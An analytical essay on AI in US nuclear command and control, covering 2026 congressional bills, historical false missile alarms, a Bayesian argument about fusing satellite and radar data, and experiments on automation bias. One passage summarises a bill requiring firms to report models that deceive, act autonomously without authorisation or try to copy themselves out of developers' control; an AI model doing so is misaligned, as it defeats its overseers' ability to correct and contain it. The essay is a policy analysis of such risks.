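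The clause may be too broad in another way. Computers already do some of the work of executing a launch, such as encrypting the order, and the clause might forbid an AI tool that only helped a genuine order get through.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, repeats the ban on executing a launch and adds a ban on using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". It is also the only one of the bills that might put conditions on AI in nuclear warning and advice. The defence secretary would have to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". Before the Pentagon could deploy a system for such a use, an official at under secretary level or above would have to confirm in writing that it had undergone realistic testing and legal review, and that there were records of its known failure modes, procedures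 for overriding it and a fallback if it broke down. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

Each system would also need an identifiable person in charge who was trained in its limits, could see the basis for its main outputs "to the extent technically feasible", and had the "practical ability" to override it. This is closer to meaningful human control than the definition in the 2023 bill, because it covers what the person knows as well as what they may do. Another section would require AI companies to tell the Pentagon within seven days of discovering seriously worrying behaviour in a model, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. They would have 72 hours to report a model that tried to copy itself out of their control.

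The bill does not make clear whether the secretary must designate missile-warning software, which is the point that matters most for nuclear warning. Its definition of "high-consequence" includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", which would cover warning software. But the list of uses that the secretary *must* designate mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with target selection and launch, and the bill already bans AI from both. A secretary could therefore argue that designating warning software is optional.

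Speaking to Responsible Statecraft, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, questioned the value of a law that lets an under secretary with close ties to defence contractors approve high-consequence systems. In the same article, however, Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association supported requiring the Pentagon to justify any new AI tool in nuclear matters. González's objection is fair, but a written approval at least creates a record and identifies an official whom Congress can question.

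On 8 June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defence spending and on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would stop the defence secretary from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, "except as may be provided in another statute". The committee largely adopted their version.

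The word "autonomy" is an improvement. Slotkin and Gillibrand would restrict only AI, which they define by reference to a 2020 law that describes systems able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions by building models from their inputs. It is debatable whether that definition covers a machine that fires when a radiation sensor trips and a telephone line goes dead. Perimeter's designers used nothing that people today would call AI, and simple rules do not make an automatic launch system safer.

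### The clause in the 2027 defence bill

Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, which included most of the Coons–Reed language. As Liang reported, the bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

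The clause has better prospects than its predecessors because it is in a bill that Congress almost always passes in some form, and because the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Slotkin had predicted this, telling the news site NOTUS that a measure in the base text must have support from both parties. But the committee approved the whole bill by 18 to 9, and Slotkin and Gillibrand were among the nine Democrats who voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The bill authorises more than a trillion dollars of spending and two new types of shorter-range nuclear weapon, so the votes are weak evidence of members' views on the AI clause.

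The bill then stalled in the Senate. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and party leaders were still trying to bring the bill up at the end of the month (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The full Senate had still not passed a bill by 15 October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

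It is not clear whether the nuclear clause has survived since then. The House and Senate must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wanted.

The House Armed Services Committee's text would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, or write new guidance, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including software for planning and for developing targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". The House text leaves the content of the rules to the Pentagon, but it covers advice and targeting, which the Senate's nuclear clause does not.

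### Which stages each text covers

The table follows the launch chain from left to right. A dash means that the text has no specific rule for that stage.

| Text | Warning | Advice | Targeting | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Posture Review (policy) | Human in the loop | Human in the loop | Human in the loop | President decides | Human in the loop |
| 2023 bill (died) | – | – | No money for autonomous weapons | Non-binding statement | No money for autonomous weapons |
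| Section 1638 (law) | – | – | – | President decides | Human action expected |
| Slotkin bill | – | – | – | Unclear | AI banned |
| Gillibrand bill | Senior approval, if designated | Senior approval, if designated | AI banned | Human judgment required | AI banned |
| Senate's 2027 nuclear clause | – | – | – | AI and autonomy banned | Unclear |
| House committee's 2027 text | – | Pentagon to write rules | Pentagon to write rules | – | – |

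The Posture Review's row holds only if the steps in question are "critical", which the government would decide for itself. The Senate clause is unclear about execution for the opposite reason to Slotkin's. It bans a machine from *deciding* to launch, so a president could make the decision and leave the rest to software. Section 1638 would still discourage this, but only as a matter of policy. Combining the Senate clause with Slotkin's would close the gap and add only a few words.

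The empty cells on the left are the bigger problem. Suppose the Pentagon bought software that merged satellite and radar data, reported an attack with high confidence, ranked the options in the president's book and recommended one. The president approved it three minutes later, and the crews turned their keys. Slotkin's bill and the Senate clause would both allow this, because a person made the decision and people carried it out. The 2023 bill would not apply, since none of the software is a weapon. Gillibrand's bill might require an under secretary's signature beforehand. Its ban on AI target selection might not apply, because human planners had already chosen the targets in the book and the software only ranked the plans.

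Other parts of the Coons–Reed bill could cover some of this software by requiring a senior review of AI capabilities before development and again before fielding. Software whose failure would severely affect a mission would fall into a higher risk category, and missile warning would seem to belong there. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the review, and a warning system is not a weapon. Liang adds that the Pentagon office responsible for testing these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

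None of the bills clearly stops the Pentagon from building an automatic launch system either, because each nuclear clause applies to *using* AI. Slotkin's office said its safeguards would apply from development onwards, but the text does not support this. The nuclear clauses could have covered development, as Gillibrand's bill does in its separate rule on autonomous weapons, which makes it illegal to "develop, procure, field, or employ" them. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter ready and planned to switch it on in a crisis. A similar American system could comply with these bills until somebody activated it.

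### The objections

The United States already has a policy of human control over nuclear launch, so the bills could be seen as unnecessary. The NSCAI called it existing policy in 2021, two administrations have since put it in writing, and no president has shown any wish to give up the launch decision. The sponsors of the 2023 bill said they wanted to turn the policy into law so that a later administration could not quietly drop it. According to ExecutiveGov, Markey said that people must stay in the loop on life-or-death decisions, above all for the most dangerous weapons. Reed also wanted to give other countries a framework to follow.

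In 2026, the Trump administration kept the nuclear promise but ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons, which supports the sponsors' case by showing how easily an executive rule can change. Still, the objection is partly valid for the narrowest bills, because a law that covers only the decision protects the part of the policy that presidents are least likely to abandon. The promise about "informing" the president is more likely to weaken, since keeping a person in every step of the warning process takes time and money. Only Gillibrand's bill might help preserve that promise.

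A constitutional objection is that Congress may not tell the commander in chief how to use the country's weapons. The Constitution gives command to the president, but it gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Congress already regulates nuclear forces in some detail. The Senate's 2027 bill would reinforce an existing ban on cutting the land-based missile force below 400 or reducing its alert level, and few people think that unconstitutional. (It is an odd companion for the AI clause, since missiles on high alert are a large part of why a president would have only minutes to decide.)

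Slotkin responds that her bill protects the president's authority by keeping the decision with the commander in chief. This is convincing in ordinary cases because the president could still order any strike on any target, unlike under proposals that would require Congress to approve a first strike. The bills also place their duties on the Pentagon and the defense secretary rather than on the president.

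The hard case is a president who wants to switch on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis. The president could claim that choosing how to retaliate is part of command. Under Justice Robert Jackson's influential opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress, so a clear statute would help anyone who resisted the order. The statute might do no more than that, because a court could hardly rule in time and presidents sometimes sign defence acts while saying they regard certain sections as advisory.

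This makes the lack of penalties less important than it seems. González questioned the point of these laws if offenders faced only light punishment, but even a long prison sentence is unlikely to deter a president or general who believes a nuclear war has begun. A ban would have most of its effect years before any launch decision, when Pentagon lawyers review a proposed system and officials request money to build it. That is another reason to ban developing such a system as well as using it.

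The last objection is that a ban might block useful automation. On the day Gillibrand introduced her bill, Trump signed an executive order on AI that called for it to be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats" (Defense One, 2026). William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight of AI in targeting but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen its rules as the technology improved.

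All the sponsors have tried to reassure such critics. Slashdot's *Nuke Launching AI Would Be Illegal Under Proposed US Law* reports that Buck said in 2023 that AI could be appropriate for other military purposes. Gillibrand said in her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that she did not want "to stifle technological progress", and her bill lets AI support analysis and make recommendations. Coons and Reed went furthest, making it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of AI and autonomy as far as practicable.

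The military would lose almost nothing from a ban on AI in the launch decision, since hardly anyone apart from advocates of a dead hand wants to automate it. It would lose more from a ban on AI in target selection. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) cites American engineers who expect targeting systems to go from handling 400 targets to 5,000, which is more than people can check. But target numbers are growing this way in conventional war. Nuclear planners choose most of their targets in peacetime and have time to do it themselves, so Gillibrand's ban would mainly matter when a president wanted a new option during a crisis.

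A complete ban on AI in missile warning would be the hardest to defend, because software that recognised a false alarm could prevent a war. Congress could instead require testing, a named official and an independent check before a warning reaches the president. Gillibrand's bill requires testing and a named official, though the secretary might be able to exempt warning software from both requirements.

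## AI in missile warning

The main safeguard against a false missile warning is comparing satellite data with radar data. AI could make each kind of sensor more accurate, but it could also merge their data so early that neither can be used to find errors in the other. None of the bills before Congress would clearly prevent that.

### Why two kinds of sensor

The first sign of a missile launch is heat, which six satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect from geostationary orbit, where each stays above the same part of the Earth, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the warning system compared this heat with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the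 ground can have similar signatures. If operators make the system less sensitive to avoid false alarms, they may miss a real missile.

Warning officers spend much of their time determining that events are not attacks. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences about events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. The highest-level conference, which brings in the president, had never been held.

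Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England provide the other kind of evidence, according to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), which draws on a redacted 2011 instruction for warning crews. A radar bounces radio waves off the missile itself, so it can track the missile after its motor burns out.

Radars and satellites detect different things, so they tend to produce different false alarms. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. In October 1979 another radar identified a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine. Neither the moon nor a dead rocket gives off the heat of a burning motor. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can register on a satellite as a rocket motor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

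Dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radar must agree, guards against errors that affect only one type of sensor. Two satellites looking at the same place from different angles are a weaker check. This "stereo" coverage helps to locate a missile, but whatever looks like a missile's plume to one satellite may look like one to the other.

Dual phenomenology takes time that a president may not have, and it can't establish intent. Two sensors can both detect a rocket that isn't part of an attack. The 2011 instruction states that crews can adjust the rate of false reports, but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

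### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved to the regular display. It calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure.

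The alarm lasted six minutes and ended when satellite data did not confirm it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the radar sites reported no attack and that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million site.

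The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller phoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch, and soon ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed an attack from submarines.

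A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were false, because the numbers matched no plausible plan of attack and differed from post to post. Most importantly, the sensors had detected nothing. The officers knew this because the warning satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, as well as to NORAD for processing. Every false missile had come through the NORAD feed.

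NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater list the repairs. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending out, which its staff had previously been unable to see. Strategic Air Command, which had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, now told the officer to compare NORAD's version with the direct data first under most conditions.

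One of these alarms almost reached President Jimmy Carter. An aide phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then phoned again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began in the small hours and a chip writing twos could produce the number 2,200.

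Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machines. Their conclusion is fair, but the officers had a second source of data, and there was no crisis to make an attack seem likely.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. According to Physics Today, Petrov reasoned that an American attack would begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

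The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the false alarm, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year. Some of them might have taken the same warning of five missiles for a real attack.

In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Black Brant XII, a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. A lone missile from that direction could have been the start of an American attack. Slides on the incident by the physicist Postol (2022) illustrate this fear by showing how a nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind Russia's warning radars. The alert reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear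 briefcase. It ended within minutes, when the crews saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

No missiles had been launched in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and other sensors exposed the error by detecting nothing. The 1995 alarm involved a real rocket, so a second sensor would have been less useful, because a satellite that detected the rocket would have made the alarm more convincing. The Americans had a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in an exercise and one appeared to be on a course that might reach the United States.

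### What the Pentagon is building

The best-documented AI project in missile warning is the Space Force's filter for false missile tracks, which Northrop Grumman developed. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reported that staff were tracking more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A Northrop manager told C4ISRNET that the problem grows as satellites improve, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

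In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false missile tracks, Northrop's filtering software removed 80 percent of the false tracks and kept every real one. The operator still makes the final decision about the remaining tracks. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force planned to install the software in the SBIRS ground stations in 2025.

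The trial is encouraging but may be weaker evidence than it seems. If real tracks were as rare in the sample as in the live data, the sample contained only about 80 of them. A filter that wrongly discards 2 percent of real missiles on average would still keep all 80 about one time in five. The sample may have contained many more, which would make the result stronger evidence.

The filter would not have prevented the alarms of 1979 and 1980, which started in computers that handled the data after it left the sensors, but it might have helped in 1983. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with known missile signatures. American satellites did a simple version of this in 1980, and machine learning could do it with many more launches and features. AI might also have detected that the 1980 numbers were implausible, but NORAD dealt with that fault by changing its messages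 and adding an error-checking code.

The Defense Innovation Unit's planned system for combining satellite, radar and intelligence data would go much further. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the unit's call for bids that closed in September 2026, also asks for live video, and for new data to appear in the combined picture within five seconds, preferably two. The software should attribute events to particular actors. Its alerts should include confidence scores and support anything from analyst approval to full automation.

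The call for bids does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as help for missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. The call is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon intends to use AI to judge whether Russia has launched a nuclear attack.

Warning of regional missile attacks is hard to keep apart from warning of nuclear attack on the United States because, as Hayes shows, both rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground stations. Their standards are very different, however. Regional commanders have chosen to accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops under fire would rather take shelter needlessly than too late. The 2011 instruction treats a missed missile in the regional system as a "mission failure", while crews who issue a false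 report must send out a cancellation. An operator must normally take two actions to release a regional warning, but a site commander may waive the second in a crisis. Software built to the regional standards would be too quick to report an attack if its results also reached the people who warn the president.

Much less is publicly known about Russian and Chinese warning systems. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. A country building such a system now could include machine learning from the start, before its officers have learned from experience how the sensors go wrong.

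### How much one alarm proves

Even a very accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time when real attacks are extremely rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack in a calm hour is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack every 1,100 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 hours, or about once every eleven years.

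In 10 billion calm hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

A second sensor that is equally good and fully independent would confirm 980 of the 990 detected attacks. Both sensors would give a false alarm at the same time only once in the 10 billion hours, so two alarms together would mean a 99.9 percent chance of attack. The whole gain comes from how rarely the sensors give false alarms at the same time.

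Suppose next that one AI model processes the data from both sensors, and that a tenth of the time, whatever causes a false alarm from one sensor's data also causes one from the other's. Of the 100,000 false alarms, 10,000 would now involve both sensors. When both sensors raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only about 9 percent.

For a crisis, the table raises the starting odds to 1 in 1,000 an hour. That is extremely high, since over two weeks it would add up to more than a one in four chance of war. Leaders who expected a first strike, as some Soviet officials did in 1983, might believe the odds were about that high.

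| Situation | Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Calm hour | One alarm | About 1% |
| Calm hour | One alarm, second sensor detects nothing | About 0.01% |
| Calm hour | Two independent alarms | 99.9% |
| Calm hour | Two alarms through one shared model | About 9% |
| Crisis | One alarm | About 99% |
| Crisis | One alarm, second sensor detects nothing | About 50% |

The last row applies only once the missiles should have come into the second sensor's view. It is the most worrying row because it describes the evidence that ended the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. If the radar detects no missiles, an attack is extremely unlikely in a calm period, but in a severe enough crisis the chance of one is still 50%.

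These results depend on the leaders starting with the right odds of an attack. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000 an hour but they believed it was 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would make them 99 percent sure of an attack when they should be about 50 percent sure. No sensor can correct that mistake, because it is a mistake about what the other government is likely to do.

### Better sensors, or one shared mistake

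The crisis figures are a strong argument for using AI in missile warning. If one false alarm could convince a frightened government that it is under attack, the best protection is to prevent the alarm. If AI eliminated 80 percent of false attack warnings, false alarms would coincide with crises one-fifth as often. The 80 percent figure is generous, because the Space Force's trial measured false tracks, most of which never become attack warnings.

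Separate models for the sensors can also provide that benefit. If different teams used different data to train one filter for the satellites and another for the radars, two alarms in a calm hour would be even more convincing than before. If a single model handled both and removed the same 80 percent of false alarms, two alarms would mean only about a 33 percent chance of attack. To match the old pair of independent sensors, the shared model would have to make false alarms 10,000 times rarer.

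Fusion has advantages. A program that compares all the sensors can detect within seconds that one satellite is reporting plumes that no other sensor can find. Fusion may also be the only way to track some newer weapons. Hayes doubts that a warning system designed around ballistic missiles can reliably track cruise missiles and drones, which give satellites and radars less to detect. Merging data does not in itself destroy information, because a model that weighed both inputs correctly, including the chance that they share a fault, would reach the same answer as Bayes' rule.

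It is hard to know whether a model weighs them correctly. Engineers can train a filter to recognise missiles using the many launches recorded from tests, space flights and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. But there are no examples of a nuclear attack on the United States, so software meant to recognise one must learn from simulations. The Defense Innovation Unit says it will favour bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. Such simulations reflect their designers' ideas about how Russia would attack. The false alarm of 1979 came from a simulated Soviet attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might have classified it as real with high confidence.

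Someone might also deceive the system on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a February 2026 Pentagon request for missile-defence sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles. An attacker who knew how a filter worked might try to make real missiles resemble the tracks it discards. A third country or a terrorist group might try to imitate an attack. Faking a rocket's heat for a satellite and its body for a radar at the same time would be very hard, but inserting false data after the system has merged the satellite and radar data would take only one successful intrusion.

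Warning software that uses intelligence reports can lead a commander to count the same fact twice. If the software receives a report that Russian forces are on alert, it may raise its estimate of the odds of an attack before any sensor reports a launch. A commander may then see its 99 percent confidence score and become more worried because of the alert, even though the score already reflects it.

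Suppose the false alarm of June 1980 had appeared on a fused display, which combines sensor data into a single picture, and the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had no direct feed from the sensors. The officer could then have checked the warning only by calling a colleague at NORAD. If the colleague's screen showed the same fused picture, the call would have reinforced the error. The officer would have had the same authority to dismiss the alarm, but much less reason to do so.

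A confidence score would not solve this. A model that wrongly assumed its inputs were independent would give a 99.9 percent chance of attack when the correct figure is 9 percent. The score would look the same as a correct one, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output. The NORAD commander could still declare the warning false, and the president could still decline to fire, so human-only launch authority would be intact. But both would be relying on one model's output while believing that two kinds of sensor had separately detected an attack.

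The Defense Innovation Unit requires bidders to provide "transparent reasoning" and a record of where each piece of data came from, which could let an analyst trace an alert back to a single faulty sensor. On Blair's timetable, however, warning teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their report. An explanation from the model that produced the alert is also not independent evidence. Showing crews the raw satellite and radar data next to the fused picture would be a better safeguard, provided they have the training and time to read it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make much the same comparison after June 1980. The comparison works only if data from at least one chain of sensors reaches people without passing through the shared model.

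## AI advice to nuclear commanders and its effect on their judgement

A commander who receives a correct warning still has to judge what the other side intends and how to respond. AI can help with both. The Lima sentence and most of the bills in Congress do not restrict such advice, because a person makes the decision afterwards. But software that selects the facts, interprets them and ranks the responses may leave that person little to decide.

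### What AI does in nuclear forces now

In October 2024 General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". The current commander testified in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball quoted both commanders in a July 2026 speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

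Both statements are consistent with the American promises to keep a human in the loop, because that human can still read an AI system's interpretation of the data.

The commander said that AI helps to analyse and interpret "vast data streams", and linked this to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. This description could cover software that forecasts which bomber parts will fail, or a chatbot that summarises intelligence on Russian submarines. Only the second would inform a nuclear decision. STRATCOM's staff also do ordinary planning and office work, which the commander may have been describing, so the testimony is compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear AI was a low priority at the Pentagon.

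There is much better evidence about conventional war. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting tool, combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

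The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, argues that this kind of AI is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. It focuses on "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. The article relies largely on inference from official documents, contracts and commanders' remarks, so it is better evidence that the military wants such a system than that one already works.

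Rules about who may launch nuclear weapons do not cover conventional strikes on nuclear launchers. An AI system could advise that an enemy was about to fire, and a general could order an attack on the launchers with conventional missiles. The enemy, fearing the loss of its arsenal, might then launch its remaining nuclear weapons.

Little is known about other countries. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) asserts that China and Russia, like the United States, are racing to put AI into nuclear command, but it gives no evidence for either. States' public promises are better documented. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said "in some form" that people will control nuclear use. The seven include Russia, which has joined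 none of the pledges described earlier.

### Settling the choice before anyone chooses

A president's nuclear briefing lasts about a minute, so the officers and intelligence analysts who now prepare it have to leave out nearly everything. If software made those choices, it might omit a report that would have changed the president's mind, and the president wouldn't know to ask for it. Human staff also leave things out, but staff from rival agencies tend to leave out different things, and a president can ask one of them what the others think. If every agency used the same model to sort its reports, they might all omit the same report.

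An interpretation added to a fact is harder to notice than a fact left out. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a hypothetical military exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparation. The danger comes from the official's interpretation, not from an error by the software.

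AI software could also interpret the enemy's movements for a commander. Its summary might describe missile launchers as dispersing "as they would before an attack" or "as they would if the enemy feared an attack", since moving a launcher also protects it. Both descriptions are true, but the first makes a pre-emptive strike look prudent, while the second makes it look like the action most likely to start a war.

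Critics most often mention time pressure. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may bias leaders towards escalation partly by speeding up decisions to use force. This is only partly right for a nuclear attack already under way, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit, and software that shortened the staff work would give the president more time to think.

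The critics have a better case in a slower crisis, because AI can create a deadline where there was none. Suppose the software predicts that the launchers will reach a forest in twenty minutes and that nobody will be able to find them afterwards. A decision that could have waited until the next day now has to be made within those twenty minutes. The president can still let the launchers go, but will find it much harder to ask for a second opinion.

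### The menu of options

AI could also draft and rank the possible responses. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders could receive "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out creative solutions. Psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies risk perception, and security scholar Herbert Lin have evidence that the contents of a menu affect people's choices even when every fact on it is correct.

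*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Later, all of them saw both strikes side by side and chose again.

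| What participants saw | Supported the strike killing 100,000 | Supported the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both strikes | About 35% | 5.1% |

(The 35 percent is a subtraction, from a total of 40 percent who chose one strike or the other.)

When people saw just one of the two strikes, a death toll twenty times as high reduced support by only four points. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. They add that comparing the two strikes did not correct it, because the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable.

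The figures support the first claim better than the second. The smaller strike gained only about three points from the comparison, while the larger one lost more than twenty, even though only the option presented alongside it had changed. An officer or program that draws up the list of options can apparently change opinion much more by choosing the alternatives than by changing the death toll.

That influence could also do good. A program might make a president less willing to order a large strike by always showing the alternatives of a smaller strike, a conventional response or waiting. Slovic and Lin note that people struggle to imagine the long-term effects of nuclear war, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation. Software could show these effects too, but someone would have to decide to include them, and a military planning tool is more likely to show whether the strike destroys its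 targets.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. A planning tool would produce such projections. If the tool predicted 20,000 American deaths in a ground war when the right figure was 5,000, a president would have no way to discover the error in the time available, and the inflated figure would push even a reluctant president towards a nuclear strike.

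Other biases may affect leaders in a similar way. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting a plan to go faster and better than similar plans have gone), the prominence effect (letting the most salient goal outweigh the others) and the illusion of validity (feeling sure of a judgement because the evidence tells a coherent story). Language models are very good at writing coherent stories, so a summary that plays down disagreements among ten intelligence reports may make a leader more confident than the reports themselves would.

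None of these surveys included AI, and the participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question. The surveys show weaknesses in judgement that AI advice might exploit or correct. Other researchers have directly tested how strongly people defer to such advice.

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss problems the machine doesn't report. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct output from the ship's combat system.

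In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly made some recommendations wrong. They found that over-reliance on AI varied with knowledge in a pattern that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

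In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people aged 25 or under in the earlier survey who had been to university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
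| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

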